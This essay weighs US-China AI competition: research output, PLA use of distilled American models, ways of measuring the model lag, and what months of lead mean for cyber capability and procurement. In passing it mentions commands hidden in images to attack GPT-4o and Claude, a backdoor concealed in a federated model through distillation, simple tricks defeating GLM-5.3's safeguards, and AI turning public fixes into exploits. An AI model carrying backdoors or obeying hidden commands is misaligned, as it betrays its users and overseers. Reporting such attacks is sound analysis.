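By most counts, China now contributes more to published AI research than the United States. Stanford HAI found that China leads in the number of papers and in citations, and that it had 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Authors based in China led 40% of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, published in 2025, twice the share in 2020, according to The Wire China. Companies in China publish more papers than American ones, according to a preprint described by the blog Roughly Daily.

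The United States still does better on some measures of quality. It released 50 notable models in 2025 to China's 30. *Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science* (Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson, 2026) found that American scientific papers using large AI models had more impact than Chinese ones, even when the models were of similar size. American companies also have unpublished knowledge about training the world's best models, so the United States can lead in overall knowledge even if China leads in published knowledge.

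Chinese papers are useful to Americans because they describe methods that work close to the frontier. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising very large mixture-of-experts models, which save compute by using only some of their weights for each token. Leading American models now use this approach too. DeepSeek didn't invent it, but its papers and weights gave other developers a detailed example to study.

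An American company can now read such papers and keep its own best methods secret. This helps the company as long as Chinese developers keep publishing, but it is less clear that it helps the country. Suppose an American developer finds a method that cuts the cost of training by 20%. If it keeps the method secret, the best American model's lead grows and Chinese companies may go without the method for a while, but American universities and start-ups also go without it, and the rest of American industry gains nothing. Anyone who agrees with Jeffrey Ding that power comes from spreading a technology widely would count that as a loss.

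A government limit on ordinary university research would probably hurt the United States more than China. Chinese researchers could still read one another's work, which is now a large part of the field, while American researchers would lose readers who find mistakes and improve on their results. Beijing might also respond by restricting Chinese papers or weights. A limit could be worthwhile for a rare discovery that gave a large advantage and was hard to reconstruct from a product. NSDD-189 lets the government classify such a discovery if it comes from federally funded research. But the discovery would more likely come from a private company, and American export rules generally exempt information that is already published, so the company would usually decide whether to release it.

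## Chinese military use and the value of a short lead

Supporters of tighter controls worry most that AI capability acquired by Chinese companies and universities will reach the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. PLA researchers have written openly about using American models, and PLA units publicly advertise for AI suppliers. These documents are good evidence of what the PLA wants, but not of what it has. If Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, the PLA might get much the same capability a little later anyway, so the harm from a leak depends on how much the PLA gains from having it those few months earlier.

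### Research papers that use American models

In July 2026 Reuters reported that military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, based on its review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents (article republished by MyJoyOnline). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters added about two dozen military-linked cases. Cheung also published a separate account, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026), but it and the Reuters article rely largely on the same papers, so they hardly count as independent confirmation of each other.

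The researchers used American models in quite different ways, and some of the papers closest to combat name no American model at all.

| Institution | Task | American model | How researchers used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | Summarising program code | GPT-3.5 | As a teacher |
| Xidian University and a People's Armed Police counter-terrorism laboratory | Step-by-step reasoning | InstructGPT | As a teacher |
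| North University of China | Classifying social media posts | Claude 3 Haiku | To generate training data |
| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | Hiding written commands in pictures of tanks and warships | GPT-4o and two versions of Claude | As targets of the attack |
| National University of Defense Technology | Analysing video on board drones | None named | – |
| Academy of Military Sciences | Recognising targets in simulated naval operations | None named | – |

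Unit 96941's paper explains why a military would want a student model. The unit's researchers could not send classified code to an outside company, so they had GPT-3.5 summarise other code, trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran that model inside military networks. They found no significant difference between the two models' summaries. The code given to GPT-3.5 was probably not sensitive, since sharing sensitive code would have defeated the purpose, although Reuters describes GPT-3.5 as processing sensitive military code. Reuters calls Unit 96941 an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, but Cheung, apparently writing about the same paper, thinks the researchers may belong to the Rocket Force, which runs China's missiles.

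The drone and naval papers describe distillation in its older sense, as a way to shrink a model until it fits on small hardware. A drone that has lost contact with its base needs a model it can run on board. Restricting access to Claude would not affect this military use of distillation, because any country can shrink its own models.

Cheung also reads too much into at least one paper. Cheung claims that researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China developed ways to hide the copying of models. But Cheung's own notes describe the paper as being about a backdoor attack in federated learning, in which several parties train one model together without pooling their data. The researchers used distillation to conceal a flaw they had planted in the shared model. That is worrying for other reasons, but it has little to do with copying American models.

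Cheung estimates that Chinese military research takes one to two years to reach print, so these papers describe experiments on the models of 2023 and 2024. Unpublished work may be more advanced, but free Chinese models have since overtaken those used in the published cases. On Epoch AI's scale of general ability, the first version of GPT-4, a better model than GPT-3.5, scored about 126. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139 in January 2025. By the time Unit 96941's paper appeared that year, its researchers could have downloaded a much better teacher than the one they had used. Neither Reuters nor Cheung reports that any of the researchers compared an American teacher with an open-weight one, a comparison that would show how much American access had helped. Cheung describes the role of distilled American models in Chinese AI as "not decisive".

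### Requests, contracts and working systems

Procurement documents are closer to actual use than research papers are. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of material for making fake videos, in at least ten languages. Many concerned ways to find ships and submarines, which the researchers link to American naval strength and a possible war over Taiwan.

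Most of the requests had fairly small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues at CSET take this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting and expected many projects to fail. They couldn't tell whether suppliers produced anything that worked or whether the PLA adopted it. Readers can't check the examples, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to them.

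A contract shows that the PLA was willing to pay for a product, but not that the product works. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related contracts from the same two years, or about one for every three requests, though the PLA may not publish every award. Of the 1,560 organisations that won contracts, only 338 won more than one, which also suggests that the PLA was trying out many suppliers.

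These figures stop just before DeepSeek released R1, so they reveal little about the language models in the dispute over distillation. The evidence from 2025 is more relevant. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that year that called for DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025). Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of documents over six months and found that private companies had won most of the contracts. Both numbers are very small for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

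Some requests were for serious military work. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could use "DeepSeek and other large models" for automated attacks.

Some in the PLA have doubts about DeepSeek's models. The Jamestown Foundation cites military experts who warn that the models sometimes assign targets too aggressively and that tests have been too small to trust. Some of this discussion seems confused. Specialists at an artillery academy reportedly considered R1 too large for small vehicles and preferred the "more compact" V3, but DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two are the same size.

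McFaul and Bresnick argue that American chips still contribute to the PLA's AI, both because Chinese companies trained many of the models on them and because PLA units request the chips directly. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s, which China cannot legally import, to run "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B for modelling electromagnetic and infrared signals. Sixteen H100s could easily run those models but would be far too few to train a leading one. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably the model DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Meta's Llama. If so, the laboratory planned to use an American open-weight model that a Chinese company had improved, and closing false Claude accounts would not have prevented this use.

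The two researchers expect chip controls to slow China's AI companies and therefore the PLA. That is reasonable if the PLA needs better models than it already has. A free model from last year may be good enough for translation or document search, while planning an attack on a well-defended network might require the best model available. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had "very likely" adapted both foreign and domestic models, some of them open, for intelligence work. The PLA therefore has several sources of models, and outsiders cannot tell how much losing any one of them would set it back.

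### How researchers measure the lag

A lag can be measured backward or forward in time. The backward lag, which is what people usually mean, is how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. The forward lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, and nobody can observe it until the follower gets there. In July 2026 scaling01, a blogger who studies AI progress, put the backward lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at about five months, but projected that Chinese models would take 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

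Both calculations need a single scale for ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number using a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model rated 150 should score 50% and one rated 142 about 17%. Software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. A model can therefore have a rating without taking every test, and success on a hard test counts for more than success on an easy one.

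Small errors in models' ratings can change the estimated lag between American and Chinese models by months. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, has a rating of about 145. The first American model above that level was OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, so Kimi was nearly seven months behind. But Kimi's rating could plausibly be from 143 to 147. At 147, the lag would be only four months, because no American model reached that level until xAI released Grok 4 in July.

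### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Other estimates range from about a month and a half to ten months, partly because they measure different things.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a much lower figure. On 3 December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Raschka compared open and closed models regardless of country, but the leading open-weight model is Chinese, so his result is also a fair guide to the lag between the two countries. The 93-day figure describes one model shortly after its release, whereas Epoch AI's average covers three years, including periods when China had no new model.

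The two also use different indexes. Raschka's scores come from Artificial Analysis, a testing company whose index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and fairly short coding problems, according to scaling01. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on that index but about five months behind on a preliminary ECI rating. Chinese developers may have concentrated on the skills that Artificial Analysis tests, which are useful to paying customers. The smaller gap may matter more to a company that wants a coding assistant, but it is a poor guide to the gap in mathematics or science.

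Public tests can also overstate a model's ability, because developers may train it on similar questions and the answers sometimes end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. This difference is probably the best reason to suspect that the headline figures are too low, although the private tests may also cover different skills.

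For military purposes, hacking ability matters more than a general average. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate for Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Three months earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months for DeepSeek V4-Pro and the older GLM-5.2. The gap had been six to ten months during most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short, separate hacking problems, but nearly seven months behind on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Good performance on short problems may therefore overstate how well a model can run a whole operation.

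The gap has not clearly closed since then. AISI reported in December that on three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the lag has "broadly held" while openly available models have become much more capable.

All these figures are based on public release dates. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and other developers also test models internally before release. The true gap between the best American and Chinese models could therefore be longer or shorter than the public one, depending on which side holds its models back longer. scaling01 thinks American companies hold theirs back longer, partly because they test more thoroughly for safety.

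### What the months are worth

Seven months means little without knowing how fast AI is improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In November 2026 it reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. If the lag is *L* months and the doubling time is *T*, the leader's time horizon exceeds the follower's by a factor of

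2^(*L*/*T*)

METR found that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, a follower three months behind would manage tasks of about 15 hours, and one seven months behind would manage about seven hours. The leader's tasks would be about 1.8 times as long as the first follower's and 3.85 times as long as the second's. If both sides keep improving at the same rate, these ratios stay constant but the gap in hours grows. After another 3.6 months, the leader would reach 54 hours and the follower seven months behind would reach 14.

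| Lag | AI doubles every 12 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 3.85 times | 14.8 times |

A model that can do tasks four times as long isn't four times as useful. The improvement might not help a translator whose documents take an hour each, but it could determine whether a hacker succeeds at a 20-hour attack that fails if the model gets stuck halfway. METR's tasks also have little in common with flying a drone or tracking a submarine, where progress may be much slower and a lag of a few months therefore less important.

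### Hacking and AI research

A lead of months matters most when the leader can use it to close off an opportunity permanently. AISI calls the lag between the best closed models and comparable open ones a "preparation time" for defenders, who can use the closed models to find and fix flaws first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations given early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August for anyone to download. In the Anthropic team's simulated tests, simple tricks defeated the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

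If a Chinese company had built the first such model and released it openly, attackers would have had it as soon as defenders did. This case is the best evidence so far that a lead of a few months can have lasting value, because nobody can exploit a flaw once defenders have fixed it. But Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic and may overstate how closely GLM-5.3 matches Mythos. If Epoch AI's estimated gap of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the model was as capable as closed models were in January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

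A head start in finding flaws also protects only the people who receive the fixes in time. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before the updated browser reaches users, and an attacker can study a fix to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 do this for six recent Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker steal the victim's saved passwords. Software companies that take months to send out updates could therefore waste most of a head start.

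In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) writes that he began to reconsider his relaxed view of the danger in October, after a wave of serious flaws became public. But he also thought the strain on emergency security teams might mean the system was working. More disclosures can mean that defenders or attackers are finding flaws faster.

AI that speeds up AI research could make each month of lead matter even more. If better models cut the doubling time in half, to 1.8 months, a constant seven-month lag would amount to a factor of almost 15 instead of about four. The lag could also grow. If the leader's tools let it do 15 months of ordinary research in a year, and the follower's older tools let it do 13, the leader would pull ahead by two months of research each year for as long as it kept the better tools.

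That is the strongest argument for protecting even a small lead, but the follower needn't be behind in the skills that speed up research. One of these is writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI calculations run fast on a chip. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a kernel-writing test, although it was months behind overall. A Chinese developer might therefore get much of the same help from its own models. It would still have fewer chips for running AI researchers and their experiments, so in this case the American advantage in compute could matter more than the lag between models.

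### Slow procurement and wide adoption

Armed forces rarely use a new model on the day it comes out. Suppose the United States has a given capability seven months before China, but its military takes 24 months to put it into service and the PLA takes 12. The PLA would have it in use five months earlier. In general, the American lead in the field is the model lag plus the difference between the two militaries' adoption times:

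lead in the field = *L* + (PLA adoption time − U.S. adoption time)

The figures of 12 and 24 months are invented, but critics of American defence procurement think the problem is real. According to Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*, the three CSET researchers wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that U.S. defence acquisition had long moved "at a glacial pace" and that the PLA was betting on incremental gains rather than waiting for breakthroughs. The PLA's short deadlines support this up to a point. But building a prototype in six months is much easier than training thousands of soldiers to use it, and the researchers have no figures on how many prototypes the PLA put into service.

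Supporters of controls can reply that only the first installation is slow. The Anhui unit wanted a cyber range that could work with DeepSeek and other models, so its operators could presumably switch to a newer model without buying a new system. A military with such software could benefit from a better model within days. A lead of a few months would then matter more in hacking or intelligence analysis, where the model performs most of the task, than in a ship or missile that takes years to redesign.

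For wide use across an economy, price can matter more than having the newest model. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro could solve every time. At advertised prices, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek 28 cents, so the same budget would pay for about 45 times as many tasks with DeepSeek. If Jeffrey Ding is right about diffusion, that price difference matters more than the five months between the two models' releases. Low prices also help hackers, who can afford many more attempts with a slightly out-of-date model.
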